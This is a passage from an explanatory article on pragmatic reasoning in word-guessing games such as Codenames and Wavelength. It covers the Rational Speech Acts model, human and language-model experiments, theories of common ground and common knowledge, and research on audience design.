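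These gains depend on each player being right about the other. Suppose a level-1 guesser could rule out MARS from earlier hints. A level-1 giver can then say "planet, 1" for VENUS even if MARS is closer to "planet", because a level-1 guesser will skip MARS. But a level-0 guesser makes no such deductions and picks MARS. If MARS is the assassin, the team loses immediately. A level-0 giver would have avoided the hint, so the simpler giver is the better partner for this guesser. In general, each player in the table works well with the one directly above or below it, and players further apart do badly because at least one of them is wrong about how the other thinks.

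Guessers can also reason too far. A giver who wants MARS but never thinks of chocolate bars might say "planet". A literal guesser would find MARS half the time, while the guesser who expects "chocolate" for MARS would find it only a quarter of the time. (If this giver wants VENUS, the same mistake helps, so over both targets it costs nothing. In the assassin example, there is no such compensation.)

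Bills and colleagues tested level-1 guessers that also estimated which word embedding the giver was using. With givers whose embeddings were among those it considered, the most successful of these guessers won 97.5 percent of games, while the best plain guesser for each giver won 92.6 percent on average. With givers who used other embeddings, the reasoning guesser won 53.4 percent and the best plain guesser 70.6 percent. The comparison favors the plain guessers, since it picks the best one for each giver in hindsight. Even so, reasoning clearly did not have the advantage with unfamiliar givers that it had with familiar ones.

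People seem to take some account of how well their partner can reason. *Beliefs About the Speaker's Reasoning Ability Influence Pragmatic Interpretation* (2025) reports such an effect in a study in which the speakers were children and adults.

### How well the model fits people

Frank and Goodman tested their model on 745 people online. Each person saw three objects, such as a blue square, a blue circle and a green square, and completed a single trial. One group bet on which word a giver would use for a particular object, and another bet on which object a giver meant by a word such as "blue". A third group bet on which object the giver meant by an unfamiliar word, which provided an estimate of P(target). The model's predictions correlated with the average bets at 0.98 for givers and 0.99 for guessers. The correlation for guessers was still 0.87 after excluding predictions of 0 and 100 percent,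 where the word's literal meaning alone determines the answer.

But a high correlation does not show that the guessers reasoned about the giver. Sikos, Venhuizen and colleagues (2021) point out in *Reevaluating pragmatic reasoning in language games* that such reasoning could identify the target in only about 17 percent of the original trials. In most of the others, either the word fit just one object or reasoning could not help. They ran a similar experiment with 3,374 people and compared RSA with a simpler model of a guesser who uses only the word's literal meaning and P(target). The simpler model's correlation with guesses was slightly higher overall (0.89 compared with 0.87), and the gap was larger where the two models made different predictions (0.84 compared with 0.69).

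One of their puzzles shows a blue boot, a blue mitt and a green boot. A guesser who hears "blue" should lean towards the blue boot, since a giver who wanted the mitt would probably have said "mitt". If all three objects are equally likely beforehand, RSA predicts that 60 percent of guessers will choose the blue boot. In the first experiment, 49 percent did, which is about chance. In a second experiment, 64 percent did. But in the matching puzzle, where the giver says "boot" and could have said "green" for the green boot, only 45 percent chose the blue boot.

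Givers behaved much more as the model predicts. When the target was the blue mitt, 94 percent said "mitt" rather than "blue", and when it was the green boot, 90 percent said "green". People in these experiments chose helpful words as givers, but as guessers they mostly failed to make use of the fact that givers do this. The setting may have discouraged careful thought. Each person had only one trial, without a real partner, and spent an average of 16 seconds on it.

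A correct guess is weak evidence that the guesser reasoned about the giver. *High Performance on a Pragmatic Task* (2023) warns that people can do well in reference games without doing so successfully, and recommends asking them how they reached their answers.

### Evidence from word-association games

In games like Codenames, a hint is rarely just true or false of a card, so f has to measure how strongly the hint and card are associated. Shen and colleagues used their measure, which is based on how often adjectives and nouns occur together, to look for boards on which literal and reasoning players would choose differently. The percentages show how often each model's top prediction matched people's most common answer. Random guessing would give 33 percent.

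| | Literal model | RSA, for three values of α |
|---|---|---|
| Guessers | 74% | 47–55% |
| Givers | 65% | 48–50% |

The literal model clearly did better for both roles, and one board shows why. Of the available pairs, "dying" fits HISTORY and PERFORMANCE best, but "violent" fits that pair slightly better than "dying" does. Under the RSA model, a giver who wanted HISTORY and PERFORMANCE would have said "violent", so "dying" must mean WEDDING and PERFORMANCE. The logic is the same as with "chocolate" and MARS, but there the difference between the clues was obvious. Here it is so small that most people would probably not notice it, let alone expect their partner to.

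Shen and colleagues selected boards on which the models disagreed, so the result doesn't show how often the reasoning goes wrong on ordinary boards. They suggest that people may have gone with their first instinct, or may need repeated rounds with a partner before they reason this way.

Kumar, Garg and Hawkins (2021), in *Contextual Flexibility Guides Communication in a Cooperative Language Game*, found more support for RSA among givers in the same games of Connector, where a clue points to two of 20 words. With free-association data as the measure of fit, the giver's first clue was among the RSA model's top five predictions 21 percent of the time, compared with 16 percent for a model based only on how close a clue was to the two targets. The margins of error overlap, and with the GloVe embedding RSA did worse than the simpler model, at 6 percent compared with 9. A simple penalty for closeness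 to the other 18 words made almost no difference, which suggests that givers concentrated mainly on the targets.

Which model better predicts guessers' choices depends on the measure. The guesser's pick was among the plain similarity model's top five predictions 43 percent of the time, but among RSA's only 31 percent. Yet RSA gave the guessers' picks a higher probability overall. This may be due more to tuning than to reasoning, because the researchers had adjusted the simulated giver inside RSA to fit the data, while the plain similarity model had no adjustable settings.

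### Language models playing Wavelength

*On the Same Wavelength?* (2025) uses the party game Wavelength, in which a clue has to convey a target position on a scale between two opposites, and guesses are better the closer they are to the target. Its test, WavelengthEval, has 50 scales with two targets each, and clues are one or a few words long. The researchers collected clues and guesses from 708 people. For a target of 70 on the scale from hot (0) to cold (100), one person wrote "early winter", and the average guess was 76.3.

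In each family of large language models tested, the largest model interpreted these clues with close to human accuracy. The models, all from 2025 or earlier, included GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, and open models such as Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3. The best model's guesses typically correlated with the average human guess at more than 0.9. However, the models were overconfident, and their guesses clustered more tightly than people's.

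Adding an RSA calculation did not significantly improve the guesses. The researchers think this is partly because the models had already assigned nearly all the probability to a few positions, which left little for the calculation to change. The models may also have already been doing similar reasoning. Their written step-by-step reasoning, which did improve their guesses, often covered other clues the giver could have used.

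Giving clues was harder for the models, and RSA helped with it. The model proposed 32 clues, used itself as the guesser to estimate how likely each one was to lead to the target, and favored the clues that did well. The table shows the average distance between the guesses and the target for clues from Qwen3 32B (2025) and for clues that people wrote, so lower is better.

| Guesser | Direct answer | Direct answer with RSA | Step by step | Step by step with RSA | Human clues |
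|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 14.39 | 7.66 | 12.25 | 6.79 | 9.85 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.18 | 9.87 | 12.74 | 8.62 | 8.54 |
| People | 15.48 | 11.92 | 14.23 | 11.61 | 8.98 |

For example, when the target was 60 on a scale from short to long, Qwen3's direct answer was "jeans", which led people to guess 84.4 on average. With RSA, it chose "novella", and the average guess was 49.0. The human clue, "Hollywood movie", led people to guess 59.

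RSA helped much more when Qwen3 was also the guesser. For direct answers, it reduced the error by 6.7 points with Qwen3 guessing and by 3.6 points with people guessing. Qwen3's best clues beat the human ones when Qwen3 guessed, but people did better with the human clues. This is another example of the gap between self-play and cross-play. The simulated guesser was Qwen3 itself, which predicted its own guesses better than it predicted people's.

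The comparison slightly favors the human clues. For each target, the researchers collected about six clues and tried each on 15 people, and the human column includes only the clue that worked best. The models are also older than the leading ones of late 2026, which may well choose better clues without the extra calculation.

Simulating a guesser can make hints worse if the simulation is poor. In Huynh's task with fixed menus, a score of 1 means always choosing the option that best singles out the target. On 125 cases where that option was not the best description of the target, always choosing the best description would score 0.69, and choosing at random would score 0.46. Seven small language models with up to 8 billion parameters, six of them versions of Qwen3, scored between 0.46 and 0.67, depending on the model and on how Huynh read off its choice. Cosine similarity between word embeddings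 scored 0.64, better than 15 of the language models' 21 results. Huynh has not yet collected human choices for comparison.

When Huynh added an RSA layer to two other measures of similarity, both moved closer to random choice. The score fell from 0.59 to 0.51 for free-association norms and from 0.65 to 0.47 for the ConceptNet database, probably because neither measure captures much about size. "Chicken egg" may bring breakfast to mind more readily than the size of a faucet. A giver who simulates a guesser with such associations will try to prevent confusions that the real guesser is unlikely to have.

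## Common ground and common knowledge

In the MARS and VENUS example, the guesser has to assume that the giver knows the chocolate bar, and the giver has to assume that the guesser assumes this. It isn't obvious where this chain of assumptions should stop. Many philosophers and economists have held that it never does, and that people who communicate or coordinate rely on common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows a fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Others doubt that people ever have common knowledge of anything.

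### Accounts of common ground

The philosopher Robert Stalnaker made common ground a standard notion in the study of conversation. Stalnaker (2002) traces the term to lectures by Paul Grice. In Stalnaker's account, the common ground consists of the propositions that the participants accept for the purposes of the conversation and take each other to accept. To accept a proposition is to treat it as true, which a person can do without believing it. *Logics of Common Ground* gives the example of a team that works on the assumption that a target is within a certain range, although some members think it isn't. Similarly, two Codenames players who know that tomatoes are botanically fruits can accept for the length of a game that they are vegetables.

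Stalnaker also represents common ground as a set of possible worlds, the ways things could be if the accepted propositions are true. Suppose MARS and VENUS are the only cards left and both players accept that exactly one is the target. The set then includes worlds where the target is MARS and worlds where it is VENUS. If the rules allowed the giver to say "It's VENUS", and the guesser accepted this, the MARS worlds would drop out. The meaning of "planet" fits both cards, so it rules out neither kind of world.

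The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024) points out that the set of worlds each person considers possible does not show whether what they know is common ground. If Betty emails Fred and Barney separately to say that she will be in town tomorrow, each man learns the same thing, and is left with the same possible worlds, as if she had sent one message to both. But only the joint message makes her visit common ground between them.

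The psychologist Herbert Clark argues in *Common ground* (1996) that people treat something as common ground only when they believe they have a proper shared basis for it. When Clark and his son look at a conch shell together on a beach, each sees the shell and sees that the other sees it too. Shared experiences like this, along with past conversations, produce personal common ground. Communal common ground comes from belonging to the same community, such as baseball fans or eye doctors.

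Common ground depends on which communities each player belongs to. If only one player is from New Zealand, the two can take it as common ground that this player knows the country's coins and politicians, but not that both do. Two New Zealanders can take facts about those coins and politicians as common ground.

### Shared knowledge that nobody has recognized

Two players may both have seen *Citizen Kane*, in which "Rosebud" turns out to be the name of a sled. If neither knows that the other has seen it, "rosebud" is a gamble as a hint for SLED. How much of a gamble depends on the other cards. Suppose GARDEN is also on the table:

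| The guesser | Likely pick |
|---|---|
| has not seen the film | GARDEN |
| has seen it but doubts that the giver has | GARDEN |
| has seen it and thinks the giver has too | SLED |

Here both players must know the film, and the guesser must also believe that the giver knows it. To be confident, the giver needs some reason to think the guesser believes this.

If GARDEN and everything else to do with flowers is gone, the middle row changes, because a guesser who has seen the film will now pick SLED and will probably conclude from the hint that the giver has seen it too. The hint has created the common ground it depended on. Clark and Marshall describe the same thing in ordinary speech in *Definite reference and mutual knowledge* (1981). "Please pass the salt" works even if the listener hadn't noticed any salt, because the request prompts the listener to look for it.

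### Clark and Marshall's regress

Clark and Marshall asked how much two people have to know about each other before one of them can safely refer to something. In their example, the Roxy cinema is showing a different Marx Brothers film every night. Ann and Bob read in the morning paper that tonight's film is *A Day at the Races*, but the late edition corrects this to *Monkey Business*. Ann later asks Bob, "Have you ever seen the movie showing at the Roxy tonight?", meaning *Monkey Business*. The rows of the table differ in who saw the correction.

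| What happened | What Ann knows | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Only Ann saw the correction, as far as she knows. | The film is *Monkey Business*. | Bob may think it is *Races*. |
| Bob circled the correction. Ann later saw his circle, but he doesn't know that. | Bob knows the film. | Bob thinks that Ann still believes it is *Races*. |
| Ann marked the correction, then secretly watched Bob find her mark. | Bob knows that she knows. | Bob thinks that Ann thinks he still believes it is *Races*. |
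| Bob circled the correction and saw Ann notice his circle. She saw him watching in a mirror, but he didn't realize it. | Bob knows that she knows that he knows. | Bob thinks that Ann thinks that he thinks she still believes it is *Races*. |

In every row, Bob might take Ann to mean *A Day at the Races*. Clark and Marshall argue that someone could always construct another such story, however many levels Ann has already checked. This leads to a paradox with four premises:

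1. Ann tries to refer to things in such a way that Bob won't pick out the wrong one or have to ask which she means.
2. To do this, she must make sure of every level: that she knows which film it is, that she knows that Bob knows, that she knows that Bob knows that she knows, and so on.
3. Checking each level takes some time.
4. People choose their words within seconds.

An infinite number of checks would take forever, so at least one premise must be false. The last two are hard to deny. If Ann checked only the first three or four levels, she would lose only a little of the assurance in the first premise, since a problem could first arise at a higher level only through an elaborate coincidence.

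Clark and Marshall accept that people sometimes do this but doubt that it is their normal method. They write that statements with more than four levels "can be obliterated by one glass of decent sherry". In one study they cite, fewer than a third of twelve-year-olds could describe a cartoon of someone thinking about another person's thoughts about the first person's thoughts. Yet children aged six to eight already refer to things successfully much of the time.

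The second premise is weaker than the stories make it seem. They show only that Ann can't be certain Bob will understand, not that he won't. In the last two rows, Bob knows that the film is *Monkey Business* and that Ann knows it too. To misunderstand her, he would have to ignore this and work out what she thinks he thinks. Many people in his position would take her to mean the film that is showing.

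### Inferring every level at once

Clark and Marshall's own solution is to drop the second premise. If Ann and Bob had looked at the correction together, each aware of the other, Ann would have good evidence for every level at once and no reason to check them separately. They adapt this idea from the philosopher David Lewis, whose 1969 book *Convention* gave one of the first careful analyses of common knowledge. In Lewis's version, a fact p is common knowledge in a group if there is some basis b that meets three conditions:

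1. Everyone has reason to believe that b holds.
2. b gives everyone reason to believe that everyone has reason to believe that b holds.
3. b gives everyone reason to believe p.

Suppose Ann and Bob sit facing each other with a candle between them. The scene gives Ann reason to believe there is a candle and that Bob sees the same scene. If she assumes that he draws the same conclusions from it as she does, she also has reason to believe that he has reason to believe there is a candle. Bob can reason the same way about her. Ann can work this out too, so she has reason to believe that Bob has reason to believe that she has reason to believe there is a candle, and so on. Lewis called the result "a chain of implications, not of steps in anyone's actual reasoning".

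Lewis was describing reasons to believe, and he later regretted calling them common knowledge. A person can have a reason to believe something without ever forming the belief. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* entry on pragmatics suggests that people form the first few levels of belief and stop when the next takes too much effort, although they have reasons for infinitely many more.

The basis can be weaker than a candle on a table, but then Ann has to assume more. Here is how Clark and Marshall's main types of basis might apply to Codenames:

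| Basis | Example | What the giver has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Community | "Fermata" for PAUSE, between two musicians | They both take each other to be musicians, and all musicians know the word. |
| Something both saw | "Visitor" for DOG, after a dog ran into the room | Both noticed the dog at the same time, are thinking normally and remember it. |
| Something one of them said | "Honeymoon" for ROME, after the guesser talked about hers | Both were paying attention, understood and remember. |

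Any of these assumptions can be false. Clark imagines a case in which he thinks that he and his son both take the shell for a snail shell, while his son thinks that they both take it for a conch. Each would act on his own belief about their common ground until a question like "What snail shell?" exposed the mistake. A giver also has to estimate the common ground, because no one can observe it directly.

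### Whether people could hold infinitely many beliefs

The relevance theorists Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson objected that speakers would have to perform "an infinite series of checks" to tell common knowledge from knowledge that people merely share. Under Lewis's conditions, three checks are enough. But the objection is still a good one against the idea that people store the levels one by one. The first four levels alone require 30 statements for two people and more than 11,000 for a guide with nine tourists, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science.

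A harder problem is whether anyone can have infinitely many beliefs. Lederman (2017), in *Uncommon Knowledge*, thinks people easily can. He knows that there isn't exactly one unicorn, that there aren't exactly two, and so on for every number, without storing each fact separately. But these facts all follow obviously from there being no unicorns, and the *Stanford Encyclopedia* entry questions whether anyone could see the 76th level of "we both know that we both know" as readily. Whether such levels count as beliefs depends on what a belief is, and philosophers disagree about that.

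### The coordinated attack and the email game

The case for requiring common knowledge starts with situations in which each person wants to act only if the other does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) uses Thomas Schelling's example of a couple who lose each other in a department store. Robert should go to the second floor only if he expects Liz to go there. She will go there only if she expects him to, so he needs to expect her to expect him, and so on. Common knowledge that both will go to the second floor would be enough for them to meet there, but something weaker might also be enough.

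In a well-known puzzle from computer science, two generals on opposite hills will win if they attack together, but whoever attacks alone will be destroyed. They can communicate only by messengers, whom the enemy may capture. If one general sends "attack at dawn", he doesn't know whether it arrived. The other can send a confirmation, but then doesn't know whether that arrived either. If neither will attack without being certain that the other will too, no number of confirmations is enough, because whoever sent the last message can't tell whether it got through.

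Real generals would probably accept a small risk. In 1989, the economist Ariel Rubinstein showed that the problem can remain even when the players simply want the best average result. His email game has two players, here named Dana and Eli, who each choose A or B. A is the right choice on ordinary days and B on special days. These are the payoffs to one player, with invented numbers:

| | Other player chooses A | Other player chooses B |
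|---|---|---|
| **You choose A** | 1 on ordinary days, 0 on special days | 0 |
| **You choose B** | −2 | 0 on ordinary days, 1 on special days |

One day in five is special, and only Dana learns which days those are. On a special day her computer automatically emails Eli's, which automatically confirms. Her computer then confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each email has a 1 percent chance of getting lost, which ends the exchange. The players then see how many emails their own computer sent, and choose. An exchange lasts for about 100 emails on average, so the players usually have dozens of levels of knowledge that the day is special. They still both choose A, for these reasons:

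1. On ordinary days, Dana chooses A, because B can never earn her more and could cost her 2.
2. If Eli receives nothing, the day is almost certainly ordinary. (The chance of an ordinary day is 0.8, compared with 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002 for a special day on which the first email got lost.) He chooses A.
3. Suppose Dana's computer sent one email and got no reply. Either her email got lost, with probability 0.01, or Eli's confirmation did, with probability 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099. It is therefore slightly more likely that her own email got lost, in which case Eli chooses A. Choosing B would earn her at most 0.4975 × 1 − 0.5025 × 2 = −0.51 on average, while A earns 0. She chooses A.
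4. Suppose Eli received one email, and his confirmation got no reply. It is again slightly more likely that his own email got lost, in which case Dana is in the position of step 3 and chooses A. So he chooses A as well.

The same calculation applies after any number of emails, so two players who reason this way never choose B, even when both have known for 50 rounds that the day is special.

### When high probability is enough

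In the same year, the game theorists Dov Monderer and Dov Samet proposed replacing knowledge with probability. People p-believe a fact if they give it a probability of at least p. The fact is common p-belief if everyone p-believes it, everyone p-believes that everyone p-believes it, and so on. Common knowledge is roughly the case where p is 1.

This explains what went wrong in the email game. When an email goes unanswered, its sender believes the probability that it arrived is just under one half. The players have many levels of knowledge, but their confidence at the next level is always below one half.

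Players can coordinate better with fewer emails. Suppose Dana's computer sends one email on special days and Eli's computer never replies. When the email arrives, Eli knows that the day is special, and Dana is 99 percent sure that he knows. Both therefore assign a probability of at least 0.99 to the email having arrived, at least 0.99 to the other assigning it that probability, and so on at every level. If Eli chooses B whenever he gets the email, Dana earns 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 2 = 0.97 on average by choosing B on special days. Eli's best response to the email is also B. They could still both choose A out of mistrust, but the logic of the game no longer forces them to.

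Lederman has a reservation about this solution. The theorems that make common p-belief important usually assume that the players are commonly certain of other things, such as the payoffs and each other's rationality. Anyone who doubts common certainty can't take that assumption for granted. But Dana needs much less to make her own decision. With these payoffs, B is her better choice whenever she thinks Eli is more than two-thirds likely to choose it, whatever her reason.

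### Coordination in experiments and simulations

People seem to notice whether information is public. In 2014, the psychologist Kyle Thomas and colleagues asked participants to choose between working alone for a guaranteed profit and working with a partner for a higher one, which they would receive only if the partner made the same choice. More participants chose to work together when they learned that a loudspeaker had announced the payoffs to both of them than when a messenger had told them, or when each had found out privately. This suggests that common knowledge encourages people to coordinate, though some participants tried to coordinate without it.

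Lederman cites several other experiments in which people acted on too little information. Participants who were distracted or had another task tended to coordinate when they should not have. He thinks people may at first treat whatever information they have as good enough to act on, then hold back if they have time to think about what the other person knows.

He also offers an explanation of coordination that doesn't need a long chain of beliefs. People mostly avoid walking into each other and pass soup to a neighbor without dropping it, and from many such cases they learn that others usually do their part when an arrangement is obviously good for everyone. Two people who look at the same object, and check that the other is looking too, can rely on this experience without asking what the other thinks they think. According to Lederman, Lewis himself thought that higher levels of expectation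 were unnecessary for explaining what people do. Common knowledge wouldn't guarantee success either. Two players could have common knowledge of the payoffs and of each other's rationality, and still both stay put because each expects the other to stay put.

Whole systems of signals can also develop without common knowledge. In *Establishing conventional communication systems* (2004), the psychologist Dale Barr simulated populations of agents that started with no agreed symbols. The agents interacted in pairs and adjusted their behavior based on the results, without tracking what anyone else knew. The populations could settle on one shared system, and were most likely to do so when agents responded to their own encounters rather than to information about the whole population.

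Lewis would not have called the result a convention, because his definition requires common knowledge, so the disagreement is partly about what the word means. But the simulations show that a community can come to use the same signals without common knowledge, although they don't show that human communities did so.

### Whether common knowledge is possible

Lederman's main argument is that common knowledge fails even where it seems most secure. He imagines a game show with two perfect reasoners, Roman and Columba, who can see each other and a toy sailboat with a mast 300 cm tall. If the mast is taller than 100 cm and both press a button, each wins $1,000. Anyone who presses alone pays $100. It seems obvious that they have common knowledge that the mast is taller than 100 cm.

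But people don't all perceive height in exactly the same way. Lederman assumes differences of about 3 percent, based roughly on experiments, and supposes that the hosts have explained this to both players. The argument then goes like this:

1. The mast looks 300 cm tall to Roman. For all he knows, it looks 291 cm tall to Columba.
2. Roman knows that if it looks 291 cm tall to Columba, then for all she knows, it looks 282 cm tall to him.
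3. So for all Roman knows, for all Columba knows, it looks 282 cm tall to him.
4. Each further level takes off another 3 percent. After 37 steps, the height is 300 × 0.97³⁷, or about 97 cm.
5. Someone to whom the mast looks 97 cm tall can't rule out that it is 97 cm tall. So by the 38th level, the players no longer know that they know that the mast is taller than 100 cm.

Each player can be sure of their own experience and only slightly unsure of the other's, but the uncertainty grows with every level of knowledge about the other's knowledge. If the difference in perception were smaller, the argument would need more steps. Lederman extends the argument to shape and color, and to the pitch and volume of speech. If the argument works, two Codenames players don't even have common knowledge that the clue giver said a word.

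Lederman's argument depends on the claim that Roman can never rule out that things look slightly different to Columba. Lederman allows that memory or what other people say might sometimes rule this out, but he expects some uncertainty to remain. A reply from 2022 argues that there are many exceptions, in which a person does know that things don't look slightly different to someone else. The chain of reasoning must run from 300 cm to below 100 cm, so a wide enough band of exceptions anywhere in between would stop it. Lederman also concedes that his premises are demanding. People seldom have public information about the exact size of their perceptual differences, so he doesn't claim to have proved that they never have common knowledge.

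The argument poses little problem for anyone who needs only a few levels. At the fourth level, the mast is still about 266 cm tall, and Roman and Columba have good reason to press their buttons.

Sperber and Wilson proposed a weaker alternative to common knowledge, called mutual manifestness. A fact is manifest to people if they can perceive or infer it and accept it as true or probably true, whether or not they do. It is mutually manifest if it is also manifest to them who shares this access. A phone ringing loudly in a room is mutually manifest to two people there, even if one is too absorbed in a book to notice it. The levels still go on without end, but they describe what people could work out rather than what they actually think, so no one needs to hold infinitely many beliefs. However, a mutually manifest fact may not affect a guess at all, because the guesser may not think of it.

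### What a single hint requires

A hint can work without any beliefs about the partner, as it did for the embedding programs that played with copies of themselves. A human giver can't count on sharing all the guesser's associations, and has to predict what that guesser will do. Many hints require only one belief about the guesser. "Wrestler" works for UNDERTAKER if the guesser has heard of the wrestler and no other card fits better. "Rosebud" requires more when GARDEN is on the table, because the guesser's pick also depends on what the guesser believes about the giver. A guesser who reasons further may add another level of belief, but the giver needs only as many levels as the guesser uses. Lederman suggests that even in conversation, people may need no more than two levels of shared knowledge to settle what context-dependent words refer to.

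The email game doesn't change this. Its players must each decide whether to take a risk that pays off only if the other player takes it too. In Codenames, the giver has already acted when the guesser chooses, and the guesser has to pick at least one card. The giver can choose the hint most likely to work and accept that it will sometimes fail.

More levels can still be useful, and they change what people do in an example from the *Stanford Encyclopedia* entry on common knowledge. Two diners at a barbecue have sauce on their faces. Each can see the other's face but not their own, so both already know that somebody is messy. The cook announces that at least one person is messy, then rings a bell repeatedly until every messy diner has wiped their face. Neither moves at the first ring. Each then realizes that the other must have seen a messy face, or they would have reached for a napkin, so both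 wipe their faces at the second ring. From the announcement, each diner learned only that the other also knew somebody was messy. Three messy diners would need three levels, so the number is finite even here.

Openness also makes it harder for people to deny what they meant. If a driver stopped for speeding asks, "Can we settle this right now?", the officer may be sure that the driver is offering a bribe, and the driver may be sure that the officer has understood. Even then, the driver can claim to have meant something else, which would be much harder after openly offering money.

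## How well people fit a message to its listener

"Rosebud" is a sensible hint for SLED only if the giver has thought about what the guesser knows. Psychologists use the term audience design for shaping a message to fit what a particular listener knows. *Audience design in meaning and reference* (Clark and Murphy, 1982) gives the example of Anne, who wants to mention a man Pierre met the day before. Pierre may have met many people that day, but he knows that Anne is unaware of most of them. So a vague description can be enough, as long as only one man fits both the description and what they know about each other.

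People can clearly fit a message to its listener. Since the 1990s, researchers have disputed how often people do this, and whether they do it from the start or only as a correction.

### Descriptions for oneself, a friend or a stranger

Researchers can test for audience design by collecting descriptions meant for different readers and seeing who can decode them. In 1968, the psychologist Robert Krauss and colleagues asked people to name color chips, either for their own later use or for someone else. When people later tried to pick out the chips from the names, they did best with names they had written for themselves. Among names written by others, they did better with those meant for someone else than with those the writer had meant for private use. Writers evidently chose names that more people could decode when they were writing for someone else.

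Pollmann and Krahmer (2017) summarize a similar study, which Susan Fussell and Krauss ran with friends in 1989, in *How Do Friends and Strangers Play the Game Taboo?* Each participant described 30 abstract line drawings for a friend. Four weeks later, participants tried to match descriptions to drawings, using their own descriptions, their friend's, and some that a stranger had written for another friend. They matched more drawings correctly with their friend's descriptions than with the stranger's.

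This is weaker evidence of tailoring than it looks, because friends may see the same things in a squiggle. A friend's description would then be easier to decode even if the writer never thought about the reader. Pollmann and Krahmer also point out that nobody in the study wrote a description for a stranger, so it can't show that friends communicate better than strangers, although other researchers have cited it for that claim.

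*Stick or Switch* measured tailoring more directly. Participants first described abstract shapes in their own terms, and one shape was a zombie to one person, a nun to another and Darth Vader to a third. They then described the shapes for a partner. If they didn't know how the partner saw a shape, they usually kept their own description and added to it (71 percent of trials). If they did know, they switched to the partner's view on only 43 percent of trials, even though they had both descriptions available and as much time as they wanted. They stuck with their own view, with or without additions, on 38 percent. The last two figures exclude trials on which both already saw the shape the same way.

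People adjust more readily when the difference in knowledge is obvious. In 1987, Ellen Isaacs and Herbert Clark asked pairs of people to arrange pictures of New York City landmarks by talking about them. Two New Yorkers needed fewer words than two people who had never been to the city. When one partner knew New York and the other did not, the pair noticed this almost immediately and changed how they referred to the landmarks. The partners who did not know the city also learned some of the landmarks' names.

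People also adjust stories to their listeners. *Evidence of Audience Design in Amnesia* describes research in which people retold a video clip with fewer words and less information to a listener who had also seen it. In other research, people repeating a story used fewer words with a listener who had heard it before than with a new listener. This comparison matters because speakers who are tired of telling a story might shorten it for anyone.

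### Starting from one's own view

All of these studies look at finished messages. A giver could produce a well-fitted message by planning it around the partner from the start, or by first thinking of one that makes sense to the giver and then adjusting it for the partner. The second method is more likely to fail when the giver is in a hurry.

In 1996, William Horton and Boaz Keysar tested whether speakers fit their descriptions to what the listener can see. Givers described objects on a screen to a guesser who either could or could not see a second object nearby. If the target is a circle and the second object is a larger circle, the word "small" helps a guesser who sees both but means little to one who sees only the target. Givers with plenty of time used such comparisons more when the guesser could see the second object, but this difference disappeared under time pressure. Horton and Keysar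 concluded that speakers don't use common ground when they first plan a description, only when they check it.

Two later studies also found that givers neglected information about their partners. In *Let's you do that* (2007), givers guided a partner along a route, with a simple display showing where the partner was looking. They usually started to correct the partner without checking the display, and time pressure made them less likely to check. *Perspective-Taking in Referential Communication* reports two experiments in which givers revealed information that only they had. Explicit instructions to consider what the guesser knew made no difference, although the task was easy. But such slips often do little harm. For example, a guesser who hears "small circle" and sees only one circle will still pick the right one.

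Some of the neglect may come from inexperience with an odd task. In *Speakers' experiences and audience design* (2002), givers changed partners twice. They generally distinguished items a partner knew from items the partner didn't, and adjusted more at the second change than at the first, apparently because they had learned what kind of description the task required.

### Objects the giver cannot see

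Guessers have to take the other person's view into account too. In a 2000 experiment, Keysar and colleagues put the giver and guesser on opposite sides of a grid of slots, some of which were closed on the giver's side. If the giver says "move the tape", meaning a cassette that both can see, the guesser may also see a roll of adhesive tape in a slot closed on the giver's side. The guesser knows the giver can't see the roll and so can't mean it. Keysar and colleagues tracked the guessers' eye movements and found that guessers still considered objects hidden from the giver, like the roll.

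Savitsky, Keysar and colleagues (2010) repeated the task in *The closeness-communication bias*, with 48 givers and 96 guessers. The grid had 16 slots, five of them hidden from the giver. Before playing, everyone practiced both roles, and the guessers put the hidden objects in place themselves. Even so, when a stranger asked for an object such as "the mouse", meaning a computer mouse, guessers looked at least once at a hidden object that also fit the words, such as a toy mouse, on 65 percent of trials. On 15 percent, they moved the hidden object. A glance is weak evidence, since eyes wander, but the moves are hard to explain unless the guessers had briefly forgotten or ignored what the giver could see.

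Psychologists call this tendency to rely on one's own view egocentric bias, but they disagree about how strong it is. According to a strict two-stage account, people ignore their partner's perspective entirely when they first interpret a message. In 2003, Joy Hanna, Michael Tanenhaus and John Trueswell gave guessers an instruction that fit two identical objects, one of which only the guesser knew about. The private object distracted the guessers, but they were always more likely to look at the shared one. Hanna and colleagues concluded that the partner's perspective has an immediate effect, as one cue among several. This counts against the strict account, though the distraction confirms that people can't simply ignore what they alone know.

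The size of the error may also depend on the script. Savitsky and colleagues told the givers which words to use, to keep the trials comparable. A giver who knows that parts of the grid are hidden might otherwise say "the computer mouse". In 2021, Robert Hawkins, Hyowon Gweon and Noah Goodman found that givers who chose their own words did add such detail when some objects were hidden from them. The scripted instructions in earlier work were less informative than guessers had reason to expect, and guessers made fewer mistakes as they got used to those instructions. The hidden-object error is real, but scripted experiments probably exaggerate how often it would happen in conversation.

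### The tapping study

A giver who can't help starting from their own view will also struggle to judge whether a hint is good. Elizabeth Newton demonstrated this in her famous 1990 doctoral research at Stanford. *Tappers and Listeners*, from The Pastor's Workshop, describes how each giver chose one of 25 well-known songs, such as "Happy Birthday to You", and tapped its rhythm on a table for a guesser. The guessers recognized three of 120 songs, or 2.5 percent. The givers had expected about 50 percent, according to an account of the study quoted on the blog *Things of Interest and Fascination* (2006).

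The usual explanation is that givers hear the melody in their heads as they tap, while guessers hear only knocks. Knowing that the guesser can't hear the melody doesn't make it much easier to imagine the taps without it. In the terms used for Codenames, the givers estimated the decodability of their hints at about 0.5, when it was about 0.025.

Tapping is an extreme case because it removes pitch, so the giver can do almost nothing to help except choose a song with an unusual rhythm. But people also overestimate how well they convey what they mean in ordinary sentences. Keysar and Anne Henly studied 40 pairs who used sentences they knew to be ambiguous. The University of Chicago Chronicle reports that when speakers thought they had been understood, they were wrong nearly half the time.

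A Codenames giver with this kind of overconfidence would be tempted to link too many cards with one hint. The cautious players in Cultural Codes did the opposite. They may have learned to be careful because they saw at once when a guess went wrong.

### Whether it helps to know the partner well

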